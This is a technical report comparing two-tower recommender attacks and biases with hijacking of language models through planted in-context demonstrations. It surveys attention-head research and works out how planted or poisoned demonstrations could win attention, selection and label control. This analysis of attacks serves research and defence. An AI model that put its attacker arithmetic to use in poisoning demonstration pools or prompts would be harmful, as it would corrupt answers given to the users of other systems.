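# Recommender-system attacks and biases as a guide to hijacking language models through in-context demonstrations

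## How two-tower retrieval and in-context demonstrations work

A recommender system picks a few items, such as films, groceries or job openings, from a large catalog for a particular person. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Both can work by matching vectors, which are lists of numbers. One vector represents the current request, others represent the available material, and the closest matches influence the output most.

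Matching in recommender systems fails in ways familiar to the people who run them. Popular items crowd out more relevant ones, fake user profiles push products up the rankings, and a carefully made entry can appear in searches it has little to do with. Language models have a weakness that looks related. They tend to follow worked examples in a prompt, so someone who can alter or add examples can force the model toward a chosen answer, an attack called hijacking. How useful recommender failures are as a guide to hijacking depends on how similar the two mechanisms are.

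### The two-tower model

A two-tower model has two encoders, neural networks that each turn an input into a vector called an embedding. One encoder takes the user or the query, the other takes the item, and the model scores the pair by comparing their embeddings. In slightly simplified notation from *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026), the score for a user vector u and an item vector v is u · v, and the system returns the K items with the highest scores. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) describes hiring systems with the job opening in one tower and the candidate's profile in the other. Both towers can be the same network, as in *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026), where one language model encodes both users and items.

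Keeping the encoders separate saves computation. An item's vector does not depend on the request, so the system can compute and store every item vector in advance and run only the query tower when a request arrives. *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026) gives this reason for using two towers in Uber Eats search. The alternative, a cross-encoder, processes the query and document together and can pick up interactions between their words, but it requires far too much computation to run over a whole catalog. The two-tower system still has to find the largest dot products quickly, and *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) points to approximate search methods that do so while scoring only part of the catalog.

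The system computes each item's vector before any query arrives, so an attacker with a copy of the encoder has time to refine it. But the system uses the same vector for every query, so the attacker can't tailor it to each one.

How the system compares vectors matters too. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves only the angle between them. So the dot product equals the cosine times the two lengths, and as Atamaniuk (2026), in *Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval*, points out, a long item vector can climb a dot-product ranking for reasons that have nothing to do with its direction. (The query's length multiplies every score equally and changes no ranking.) Take a query vector of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and three items:

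| Item | Vector | Length | Cosine with query | Dot product with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A system that returns the top two results shows A and C if it ranks by cosine, but B and A if it ranks by dot product, even though B points furthest away from the query. If the designers scale every vector to length 1, the two measures agree and B loses its advantage. They don't always do this, and Atamaniuk notes that a system can train on cosine scores but rank results for users by raw dot product.

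### Learning from examples in the prompt

In in-context learning, a model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and made it famous with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. Using the same weights each time, GPT-3 scored 64.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

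A prompt for sorting hotel reviews might look like this:

```
The room was freezing -> bar
Breakfast was superb -> foo
The staff ignored us ->
```

Each finished line is a demonstration, an input with its label. The last line is the query, and a model that has inferred the pattern continues with "bar". Ordinary English doesn't link "bar" to complaints, so the model has to infer the rule from the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied prompts of this form, with up to twelve demonstrations, in three open models of three to four billion parameters.

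Researchers like nonsense labels such as "foo" and "bar" because they isolate the effect of the demonstrations. Real applications mostly use meaningful labels such as "positive" and "negative", which the model can interpret using what it already associates with the words. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) recounts an earlier finding that replacing correct labels with random ones often did little harm to performance. An attacker may therefore gain less from tampering with meaningful labels than experiments with nonsense labels suggest.

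Inside the model, attention heads carry information from the demonstrations to the place where the answer will appear. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, lay out the arithmetic. At each layer the model holds a vector for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by one learned matrix to get a query q. It multiplies the vector at each available position j by two other matrices to get a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. Leaving aside a scaling constant, the rest is

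- weight: aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ)
- result: r = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

The first line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The second is a weighted sum of the values. Another matrix converts r into the head's output, which the model adds to its vector for the current position.

Suppose a head gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three label positions, and the labels there are "bar", "foo" and "foo". The softmax weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so "bar" has two thirds of the head's attention. Now add a fourth demonstration with the label "foo" and a score of 3. It takes 0.64 of the weight by itself, and the share of "bar" drops to 0.24. In a top-K list a new item leaves every other score alone and can at most knock one item off the end. Under softmax it takes weight from everything already there. (A real model adds up the outputs of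 many heads over dozens of layers, so no single set of weights settles the answer.)

Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine which positions an attention head draws on, while values determine what information it moves from them. To hijack the model, a planted demonstration must match the query strongly enough to get attention weight and must carry the label the attacker wants.

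### Choosing demonstrations and reading them

Retrieval can happen at two stages of this process. In the selection stage, before the model runs, a program chooses which demonstrations go into the prompt. In the reading stage, attention heads inside the model weigh those demonstrations.

A system can select demonstrations in the same way a recommender selects items. Early systems used the same examples for every query, but many later ones retrieve new examples from a pool each time. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this step as a retriever that takes the query, selects k question-and-answer pairs from the pool, and places them before the query. In the earlier *Dr.ICL*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a two-tower model that scores each demonstration by a dot product. They used a language model to measure how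 probable the right answer became with each of 100 candidate demonstrations in the prompt, then trained the retriever to prefer the most helpful ones. With one demonstration, average accuracy on three tasks rose from 49.8% with an off-the-shelf two-tower retriever to 51.1%. With several demonstrations, the gain shrank to 0.2 points.

The same paper found that BM25, an older method that counts overlapping words instead of using two towers to compare embeddings, also beat random selection. An attack on embeddings doesn't work against BM25.

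*In-Context Learning* (Parry, Ganguly and Chandra, 2024) already describes this step in terms of search and recommendation, treating the test input as a query and the demonstrations as the documents a search engine returns. In its illustration, the test input is a review that calls a film too slow for science fiction. With one retrieved demonstration, a positive review about ideal pacing, the model wrongly answers "positive". With a second positive demonstration added, it correctly answers "negative". A demonstration does not simply push the model toward its own label, which makes it harder to forecast an attack by counting labels.

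In *RAGSys*, Contal and McGoldrick treat the language model as the user of a recommender and demonstrations as the items. They rank demonstrations by cosine similarity, with added terms for diversity and for quality, which they liken to popularity. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama-3-8B ranked a correct answer above all the wrong ones for 36% of questions with fixed demonstrations, 49% with the most similar ones, and 55% with ones chosen for both similarity and diversity. They wanted to improve accuracy, but such a large difference from the choice of six examples also shows how much an attacker could gain by interfering with that choice.

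At the reading stage, the resemblance is only formal until someone shows more. An attention head does compare a query vector with key vectors by dot product, and Yu and Ananiadou have proposed that the query and key matrices act as two towers. But a recommender computes an item's vector in advance and stores it, whereas a demonstration's key is computed anew in each prompt and depends on the text before it. A query tower also never receives the items as input, while the vector at the end of a prompt has usually drawn on the demonstrations in earlier layers before a later head compares it with them. In this respect the model is somewhat like a cross-encoder.

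Models may also do more with demonstrations than look up the best match. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models copy a nearby demonstration or combine information across the whole prompt. About a third of the 17 models favored the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference, and the rest favored the answer that fit the rule.

### What an attacker may control

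An attacker who can write a demonstration directly into the prompt skips the selection stage. The attention heads can already draw on the text, so the attack's success depends only on how the model reads it. With several demonstrations, the attacker also controls their order and how often each label appears. Luo and colleagues' survey cites work in which reordering the same examples moved a model between near-random and state-of-the-art performance on some tasks.

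An attacker who can only add entries to the pool needs the retriever to select a planted entry for the right queries and the model to then follow it. In a hypothetical case where the retriever picks a planted entry for 40% of the target queries and the entry changes the answer in half of those cases, the attack works 20% of the time. Attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, therefore depends on whether the test includes retrieval. A rate of, say, 90% for demonstrations placed directly in the prompt measures only whether the model follows them, so it isn't comparable to a rate for a poisoned pool, which also depends on the odds of selection.

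The weakest attacker has no access to the pool, but the system may later store what they write. Some systems do this by design. *Dr.ICL* (Luo et al.) mentions methods that turn human feedback into demonstrations and keep a pool that changes over time. An ordinary user's remark to such a system might become a demonstration if it survives any filtering, summarizing or relabeling before it is stored.

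An attacker's knowledge of the system is separate from their access to it. An attacker with a copy of the retriever's encoder can calculate where a planted text will land among the stored vectors. One who sees only the final answers has to guess, and can't tell from a failed attempt which stage blocked it.

### When a resemblance counts as a prediction

Any two systems built on dot products will have something in common, so similarity alone is weak evidence that they fail in the same ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example of a worthless analogy. "Has the same color as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, and swans of one color tend to gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent lines do. The philosopher Mary Hesse asked for a causal link between the features two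 systems share and the feature being inferred. This report applies her requirement through three tests. A known failure of retrieval predicts an attack on demonstrations if the same manipulation works, its effect scales in the same way, and the same defense stops it.

The lever is whatever the attacker changes, such as the number of fake entries or the length of a vector. This test is the easiest to pass and the least informative, because adding more of almost anything to a prompt will change the output somewhat.

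Scaling is stricter. Suppose n planted demonstrations each get a score s from some head and m honest ones each get a score t. By the softmax formula the planted group's share of the weight is

n·exp(s) / (n·exp(s) + m·exp(t))

The effect therefore depends on the ratio of planted to honest demonstrations, so five planted examples should matter less as the prompt grows. Under the formula, raising the planted score by 1 has the same effect as multiplying the number of planted copies by about 2.7. In top-K selection, by contrast, a planted entry has no effect until it outranks the item in place K, at which point it is selected. An attack whose effect grows smoothly with the number of copies fits the reading stage better, while one with a sharp threshold looks more like selection.

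The defense test is the one that would save people work. It also comes closest to Hesse's causal condition, because removing the supposed cause should remove the effect. In a recommender, scaling item vectors to length 1 removes any advantage a long vector has. If some hijack works by making a demonstration's key unusually long, normalizing keys should weaken it. Gao and Gao list a normalization of queries and keys for Qwen3-4B but not for the other two models they studied, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. If the retrieval analogy holds, such a hijack should have less effect on Qwen3-4B than on the other two, other things equal.

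That is a forecast, and it could be wrong. Noticing afterwards that a successful hijack resembles an old trick against recommenders carries no such risk. Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Patrick Maher's thought experiment, in which one person sees 99 coin tosses, recites them, and guesses the hundredth, while another predicts all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people trust the second person's guess about the last toss far more. John Maynard Keynes thought the timing itself had no value, and that advance predictions look stronger only because the people making them usually have independent grounds for them. Even on Keynes's view, a resemblance noticed afterwards needs other support, since anyone with a long list of recommender attacks can find one that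 looks like a given hijack.

Yu and Ananiadou used the two-tower account of attention to explain two biases that other researchers had reported in 2021, one toward the most common label among the demonstrations and one toward the most recent label. They then altered the attention computation in the ways their account suggested, and both biases shrank. This is stronger evidence than explaining biases already on record, because the changes could have failed to reduce them.

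## Whether attention over demonstrations is a two-tower retriever

Yu and Ananiadou propose a two-tower account of the reading stage. They argue that in a few heads, one matrix encodes the new input and another encodes each demonstration, and that how closely the two encodings match determines how much of that demonstration's label reaches the answer.

If attention over demonstrations is a two-tower retriever, an attacker planting a demonstration has much the same problem as one planting an item in a recommender. The planted text has to be close to the query in the space where the system compares them. Otherwise, a planted demonstration works some other way, and closeness may not matter much.

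### The argument and its premises

The argument runs through the layers of the model in order:

1. In early layers, each label's position gathers features of the example before it. After "The room was freezing -> bar", the vector at "bar" holds something about complaints as well as the word "bar".
2. In later layers, certain heads use their value and output matrices to extract the label from that vector.
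3. The query and key matrices of those same heads score how well the last position, which holds the new input, matches each label position. A better match moves more of that label into the answer.

The idea came from a toy prompt in GPT-2 Large. The prompt labels "love" and "like" as "bar", labels "eight" and "two" as "foo", and ends with "one", which the model labels "foo". Yu and Ananiadou translated the vectors of a single attention head into the vocabulary words that scored highest for each. The values at the label positions gave words like "BAR", "Barron" and "Foo". The key after "love" gave "kisses", "love" and "happiness", and the key after "two" gave "three", "two" and "twelve". The query gave "first", "one" and "1".

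That looks a lot like two towers mapping into a shared space, but the evidence comes from one head on one prompt. The other keys were messier. The key after "eight", for example, gave "blah", "french" and "google".

Yu and Ananiadou took the premise about early layers from 2023 work by Lean Wang and colleagues on how information flows through label words. They did not test it, and their experiments concern the later heads.

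### Switching heads off

They used two models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, and five datasets: financial news, news topics, Amazon reviews, hate speech and film reviews. Each prompt had four demonstrations, two labeled "foo" and two labeled "bar". They zeroed attention heads one at a time and measured how much performance fell, as well as how much each head's output raised the probability of the predicted label. In each model, six heads mattered most for "foo" and six for "bar". They then disabled each group of six and measured accuracy again.

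| Model | Correct label | All heads on | "Foo" heads off | "Bar" heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | foo | 86.0% | under 0.1% | 99.3% |
| Llama-7B | bar | 89.0% | 99.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J | foo | 81.4% | 10.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-J | bar | 94.1% | 99.9% | 51.4% |

Yu and Ananiadou summarize this as a fall in accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4% after disabling 12 heads, about 1% of the total. But the 24.4% is an average over the four cases in which they disabled the heads for the correct label, so each test removed six heads rather than 12.

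A model that could no longer do the task at all would guess between the two labels and score about 50%, so 24.4% is much worse than guessing. With its "foo" heads off, Llama answered "bar" almost every time, whether or not "bar" was right. So these heads promote particular labels, which supports the premise about value and output matrices. The table doesn't show that the heads choose a label by comparing inputs, because a head that promoted "foo" in every prompt could produce much the same numbers.

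The evidence for comparison comes from attention. Yu and Ananiadou swapped the two labels throughout each prompt, which changed the correct answer from "foo" to "bar". In Llama, attention from the "foo" heads to "foo" positions then fell by 22%, and attention from the "bar" heads to "bar" positions rose by 91%. In GPT-J, the fall was 43% and the rise was 86%. The label information in the values at those positions changed in the opposite direction, so it couldn't explain the new answer. Yu and Ananiadou concluded that attention was the main cause.

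Every prompt placed the two demonstrations that shared the query's class right before the query, so swapping the labels also moved "foo" from the two nearest positions to the two farthest. A head that favored recent positions would show the same shift without comparing anything, and Yu and Ananiadou report that position affects these scores.

The shift is also too small for a two-tower retriever. Before the swap, Llama's "foo" heads gave about 0.74 of their attention to "foo" positions and 0.05 to "bar" positions. Applying the reported changes gives roughly 0.58 and 0.11 afterwards, so the wrong label still received about five times as much attention as the right one. A retriever ranking by similarity should have reversed the order. These heads look more like detectors for one label whose strength depends on the rest of the prompt.

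### A more controlled test in newer models

Gao and Gao separated these possibilities in November 2026 by changing one part of a prompt at a time. They then copied only the keys, or only the values, from the changed prompt into the original and checked how much of the effect this reproduced. They measured effects in nats, using the natural logarithm of the ratio between the right label's probability and the wrong label's. Two nats corresponds to a factor of about seven in that ratio.

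In Qwen3-4B, swapping the labels throughout the prompt moved the answer by 7.18 nats, and the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of that effect. Keeping the labels fixed and replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class moved the answer by 2.87 nats, mainly through the keys. Replacing the sentence with a different one of the same class moved the answer by only 0.08 nats.

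This is much better evidence than the label swap, and it supports all three premises: the label position holds the class of its example, heads match the query against that class, and the values carry the label. The result covers two-class tasks with short sentences and up to twelve demonstrations.

It also shows that the match is coarse. In these tasks the keys needed only one dimension, which separated the two classes, and the particular sentence hardly mattered. An attacker may therefore gain little at the reading stage by imitating the user's wording instead of writing any sentence of the right class. But imitation could determine whether the attacker's demonstration gets into the prompt at the selection stage, where a retriever compares whole texts.

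The mechanism also has parts that an ordinary two-tower recommender lacks. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety attention heads read the demonstrations, and no single one is necessary. Disabling twenty of them together lowered the margin for the right answer by 0.74 nats, while disabling only the most important one lowered it by 0.09. About two dozen other heads suppress whichever label came last, and disabling them raised the margin by 1.39 nats.

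The reading heads also depend on repeated labels. With one demonstration per class, Qwen3-4B retrieved the right label only about 20% of the time, compared with 96% with six per class. Until some label has appeared twice, the heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, which acts as an attention sink, a position that absorbs otherwise unused attention. The requirement applies to the prompt as a whole, so a label that appears once still works if the others repeat. A single planted demonstration with a new label could therefore benefit from repeated labels in the genuine demonstrations around it. The dependence is weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which still gave a label for 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

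### Heads that encode the task as a whole

Other researchers have traced in-context learning to heads that don't seem to look up a matching example. The older candidates are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that they play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. The heads in the two-tower account also copy from earlier in the prompt, but they match on meaning instead of an identical token.

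The newer candidates are function-vector heads. Their outputs add up to a vector that represents the task, and researchers can insert that vector into another prompt. In an example from *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), inserting the antonym vector can make a model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no antonym demonstrations.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head as a function-vector head, they shuffled the labels in a prompt, replaced the head's output with its average from intact prompts for the same task, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this restored. They then disabled up to 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each.

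At first, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads hurt performance. But heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so some of the damage from removing induction heads could have come from heads that were both. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did serious harm, and the gap grew with model size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same ordering in three more models, although induction heads mattered more in two unusual designs, one that gains layers during training and one that reuses them.

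Researchers can average a function vector over prompts with many different queries, and it still works on a new one, so it can't depend on a match with that particular query. It supplies the same task to every input, unlike a retriever, which returns different items to different users. If a planted demonstration works by changing this vector, it could affect inputs that look nothing like the demonstration.

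This doesn't refute Yu and Ananiadou, because Yin and Steinhardt never tested the 12 heads from the "foo" and "bar" experiments, and some of those might well score high as function-vector heads. The tasks also differ, since giving an antonym draws on knowledge the model already has, while the meaning of "foo" comes only from the prompt. The two types of head are also linked, since many function-vector heads in the Pythia models started out as induction heads and changed during training. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse.

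Function vectors also depend on attention weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that the vector from a prompt with several examples is close to a weighted sum of one smaller vector per example. The average cosine similarity between the sum and the actual vector was at least 0.925. Attention helps set the weights, so an attacker still benefits from an example that draws more attention.

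However, when Wang and colleagues mixed examples that fit several tasks with examples that fit only one, the heads gave more attention to those that fit only one. To illustrate, "put -> put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "go -> went" rules out copying. This suggests that an attacker could use a demonstration that makes the false task unmistakable, even if it has little in common with the user's input.

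### Queries and keys that depend on the rest of the prompt

Keys depend on the surrounding prompt, unlike a recommender's stored item vectors. Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing normal runs with runs in which the examples could not draw on one another. In one past-tense task, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. Those three got 61% of the attention on examples in normal runs, but 32% when the examples were isolated, hardly more than the 30% an equal split would give them.

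So the same three demonstrations nearly doubled their share because of the text around them. An attacker who knows the model but not the rest of the prompt can't calculate a planted demonstration's score exactly, and a score measured in one prompt may not hold in another.

The query side has the same problem. Wang and colleagues replaced the query vector at the prompt's last position with one from another prompt. When the other prompt had a different new input, the swap mainly changed the total attention to the demonstrations in most of the ambiguous tasks. When the other prompt had unrelated demonstrations, attention moved away from the original prompt's unambiguous ones, though capitalization tasks went the other way. The "query tower" output therefore already contained information from the demonstrations about which ones to favor.

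Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* that the prediction of ordinary softmax attention cannot be written as the dot product of one vector for the demonstrations and a separate vector for the new input. In a simplified model without the softmax, it can. The demonstrations' vector is then an average of their features, each multiplied by its label.

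The proof concerns the final prediction. Each attention score inside a head is the dot product of a query and a key, so Yu and Ananiadou's narrower claim about scores still holds. However, Chen and colleagues had to design a new architecture to get two truly separate encoders. In a small artificial test using word vectors from Llama-3.2-1B, the new architecture scored 80% on label assignments it had to learn from the prompt, while a standard transformer scored 50%, which is chance.

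Judged by their outputs, models can still behave much like retrievers. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with conventional classifiers trained on the same demonstrations. On average, the models behaved more like k-nearest neighbors, which labels an input by its closest examples, than like logistic regression, which fits a single boundary between classes. The resemblance held when the demonstrations were relevant to the input. When they weren't, the language models did better than the classifiers, probably because they relied on knowledge from training.

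### When the labels mean something

That fallback is the reason for the nonsense labels. Researchers divide in-context learning into task recognition, in which the model identifies the task and the possible answers from the prompt, and task learning, in which it learns the link between inputs and labels from the demonstrations. Recognition may be enough when the labels are meaningful, but "foo" and "bar" require task learning.

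*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) found separate attention heads for the two processes in models of up to 34 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the same number of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had little effect, while removing the learning heads mattered as much as before. Yu and Ananiadou's experiments therefore cover only one of the two processes, and it may be the less important one in many real prompts.

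The two-tower account assigns the choice of label to heads that attend to the demonstrations' labels, which is hard to square with Yang and colleagues' results. They found that the recognition heads attended most to those labels, while the learning heads, which picked the right label, mostly attended to the new input. Gao and Gao's work offers one way to reconcile the two. In Qwen3-4B, two heads compute the class of the new input, and many later heads then use it to find matching labels. Some learning heads may compute the class, but nobody has shown that they are the same heads as those in Gao and Gao's work.

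Gao and Gao also measured how strongly the meaning of a label competes with the demonstrations. They gave three models twelve demonstrations labeled with natural words such as "animal" and "food", then swapped the two words. In all three, the pull of the demonstrations was 2.7 to 2.9 nats and the pull of the words' ordinary meaning was 2.2 to 2.7, so the two nearly canceled out when the labels were swapped.

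An attacker who wants a model to call food "animal" therefore works against the ordinary meanings of the words as well as the honest demonstrations. Across four Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the margin in favor of the exchanged labels rose from about zero to 1.05 nats, at which the exchanged label is nearly three times as probable as the ordinary one. Larger models in this range were thus easier to turn against a word's meaning, at least when every demonstration agreed. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, word meanings and demonstrations each had about 2.5 times as strong an effect as in the base model, so their relative strength barely changed.

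### How much attention planted demonstrations can win

Whatever a head matches on, it divides its attention by softmax, so the earlier formula for the planted share applies. It becomes simpler when written in terms of the gap between planted and honest scores. Suppose a prompt has m planted demonstrations and n honest ones, and the head scores each planted one higher than each honest one by a margin s:

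planted share = m·e^s / (m·e^s + n)

With ten honest demonstrations, the formula gives:

| Planted demonstrations | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 21% | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% |
| 10 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Two familiar attacks on recommenders correspond to the two directions in the table. Fake profiles raise m by adding many individually unremarkable entries, while crafted embeddings raise s by positioning a single entry to score unusually well.

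Planted demonstrations take half the attention when the margin s equals ln(n/m), so one planted demonstration needs a margin of 2.3 to match ten honest ones and 4.6 to match a hundred. Adding honest demonstrations is therefore a decent defense against an attacker who relies on copies, because ten times as many honest demonstrations require ten times as many copies. It is a poor defense against an attacker who can raise the score, because increasing the margin by another 2.3 offsets the same tenfold increase.

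The cutoff in top-k retrieval changes what each attack can achieve. If a system returns the five best entries, a thousand planted copies that all score just below fifth place are not retrieved, whereas under softmax they would take nearly all the attention. A single entry with an enormous score fills only one of the five places, but under softmax it could crowd out everything else. Once an entry scores high enough to be retrieved at the selection stage, an attacker can take more places only by adding copies. At the reading stage, raising an entry's score further still increases its share of attention, though by less and less as the share approaches 100%.

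This simplified formula covers one head, assumes that all planted demonstrations score the same, and leaves out the rest of the prompt. Gao and Gao fitted a fuller version with extra terms for the first token and the other text. On prompts with twelve demonstrations, it came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. It also predicted attention fairly well on prompts with one demonstration per class.

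With eighteen demonstrations, the two-tower model failed, predicting too much attention to the matching labels for more than 90% of heads. The heads in Qwen3-4B that attended most to those labels kept giving about 35% of their attention to the first token however many demonstrations there were, so planted demonstrations could get at most about 65% of those heads' attention. One head gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine, as if the labels were sharing a fixed total. If planted demonstrations behave the same way, adding copies stops helping sooner than the table suggests. But Gao and Gao used the same number of demonstrations for each class, so their results don't show what happens when planted ones heavily outnumber the rest.

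A demonstration's influence on the answer depends on the values and the other heads, as well as on its share of one head's attention. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* reports that in three Pythia models, some of the heads most sensitive to demonstration labels work against the correct answer. If a planted demonstration gets most of its attention from heads like those, it could make its own label less likely.

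## Popularity and position bias

Recommender systems tend to recommend widely watched films too often, just as language models tend to answer too often with the label that most of the demonstrations share. Both biases can occur without an attacker, but an attacker might exploit them by adding viewing records or demonstrations.

### Three causes of popularity bias

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more often than their relevance to the user warrants. Many people like popular items, so ranking them highly is often correct and isn't in itself bias.

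One cause of popularity bias is that a few items account for a large share of the interactions in most logs. *Test-Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2023) traces the dominance of popular items to this imbalance in the training data.

Exposure can also reinforce itself, because a recommender collects clicks only on items it has shown. In *Lessons Learned Addressing Dataset Bias in Model-Based Candidate Generation at Twitter*, Virani, Baxter and colleagues (2020) trained a two-tower model on items that earlier systems had already recommended. The model had seen almost no truly bad matches, and it recommended content in the wrong language to more than 75% of users. To simulate the problem, they trained one model on a full set of film ratings, discarded the examples it scored below a threshold, and trained a second model on the rest. As they raised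 the threshold, the second model did better on test data filtered in the same way and worse on the full test data. The simulation shows how a company that tests a system only on its own past recommendations can miss this decline, though it didn't measure popularity.

The third cause is vector length. Ranking by dot product tends to favor long vectors, and Kim and colleagues found that more popular items tended to have longer embeddings, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 across three datasets and two training objectives. With one of the two objectives, popular items also had high cosine similarity to users who had no interest in them, so length doesn't account for all of the bias.

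### How training lengthens an item's vector

Atamaniuk explains how popular items can end up with long vectors even when the training objective ignores length. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the loss depends on an item vector q only through its cosine similarity to other vectors. Stretching q then leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along q. In symbols, q · ∇L = 0.
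2. Under certain conditions, the training step Δq follows the gradient's line exactly and is therefore perpendicular to q.
3. By Pythagoras, ‖q + Δq‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖Δq‖². Every update makes the vector longer, and popular items get more updates.
4. If the system ranks items by raw dot product, the extra length becomes extra exposure.

For example, suppose two item vectors start at length 1 and every update has length 0.1. After 10 updates the first has length 1.05, and after 800 updates the second has length 3. The second item then scores nearly three times as high for a user whose vector is at the same angle to both.

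The second step is the fragile one because training changes an encoder's parameters, which does not always move the item vector along its own gradient. Atamaniuk proves that the vector's update is perpendicular if each item has its own parameters, as in a lookup table, and the optimizer multiplies the item's gradient by one positive number, with no momentum or weight decay. In small tests with 19 items, every setup that met these conditions produced perpendicular updates. Momentum, the Adam optimizer, a dot-product loss and layers shared between items each led to updates that were not perpendicular.

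The larger tests used MovieLens 32M, with 32 million film ratings, and Amazon Books, with 35 million interactions. All three setups in the table met the item-side conditions. The last two columns give the share of users' top 100 recommendations that went to the most frequent 1% of items.

| Setup (MovieLens / Amazon) | Correlation of frequency and length | Share by dot product | Share with item length removed |
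|---|---|---|---|
| Simple towers, large total movement | 0.66 / 0.63 | 72% / 60% | 29% / 6% |
| Simple towers, small total movement | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.7% / 1.0% | 0.7% / 1.0% |
| Sequential user tower | 0.57 / 0.61 | 63% / 98% | 32% / 11% |

The first two setups differed only in learning rate. In the second, the steps were still perpendicular but too small to outweigh the random differences in the vectors' initial lengths. So the theorem guarantees growth at each step, but not a visible bias.

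Atamaniuk also tried a more realistic item tower, which added a separate vector for each item to the output of a shared network. The theorem no longer covered the whole tower, but the movements stayed close to perpendicular. Length raised the top 1%'s share by only 1.6 percentage points on MovieLens but by 20 on Amazon. Cancelling the immediate growth from each item's own vector weakened the link between frequency and length. It also lowered two measures of recommendation quality by roughly 17–22%, so at least some of the information stored in the length was useful.

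Atamaniuk states considerable limits. The theorem covers a narrow class of item towers, and the experiments were designed to test a mechanism, not to show how common it is in deployed systems. Atamaniuk also observed item frequency in the data rather than varying it. The logs contained only recommendations, although the paper's argument extends to systems that share item vectors between recommendation and search.

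The mechanism carries over poorly to the selection stage of in-context learning. A demonstration retriever usually encodes every text with the same network, so the independence condition doesn't hold. Storing a demonstration or retrieving it repeatedly doesn't change its vector unless someone retrains the encoder. If the system ranks by cosine, as Contal and McGoldrick's does, the vector's length has no effect on the ranking.

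### Biases toward labels in the prompt

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports the classic measurements at the reading stage, made on GPT-3. Reordering four demonstrations could move a 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. The paper traces such swings to three biases.

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to favor the answer that appears most often among the demonstrations. It also affected tasks without fixed labels. When the model completed factual statements after four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers repeated one from the demonstrations, compared with 24.7% of the correct answers.

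Recency bias is a model's tendency to favor answers near the end of the prompt. In the same test, the model gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth example's 16.1 points too often. Recency bias could also outweigh the majority answer. When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

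Common token bias is a model's tendency to choose words that were frequent in its training text. GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist" when asked to sort entries into 14 equally common topics. How often it chose a topic correlated with how common the topic's name was on the web, with a coefficient of 0.67.

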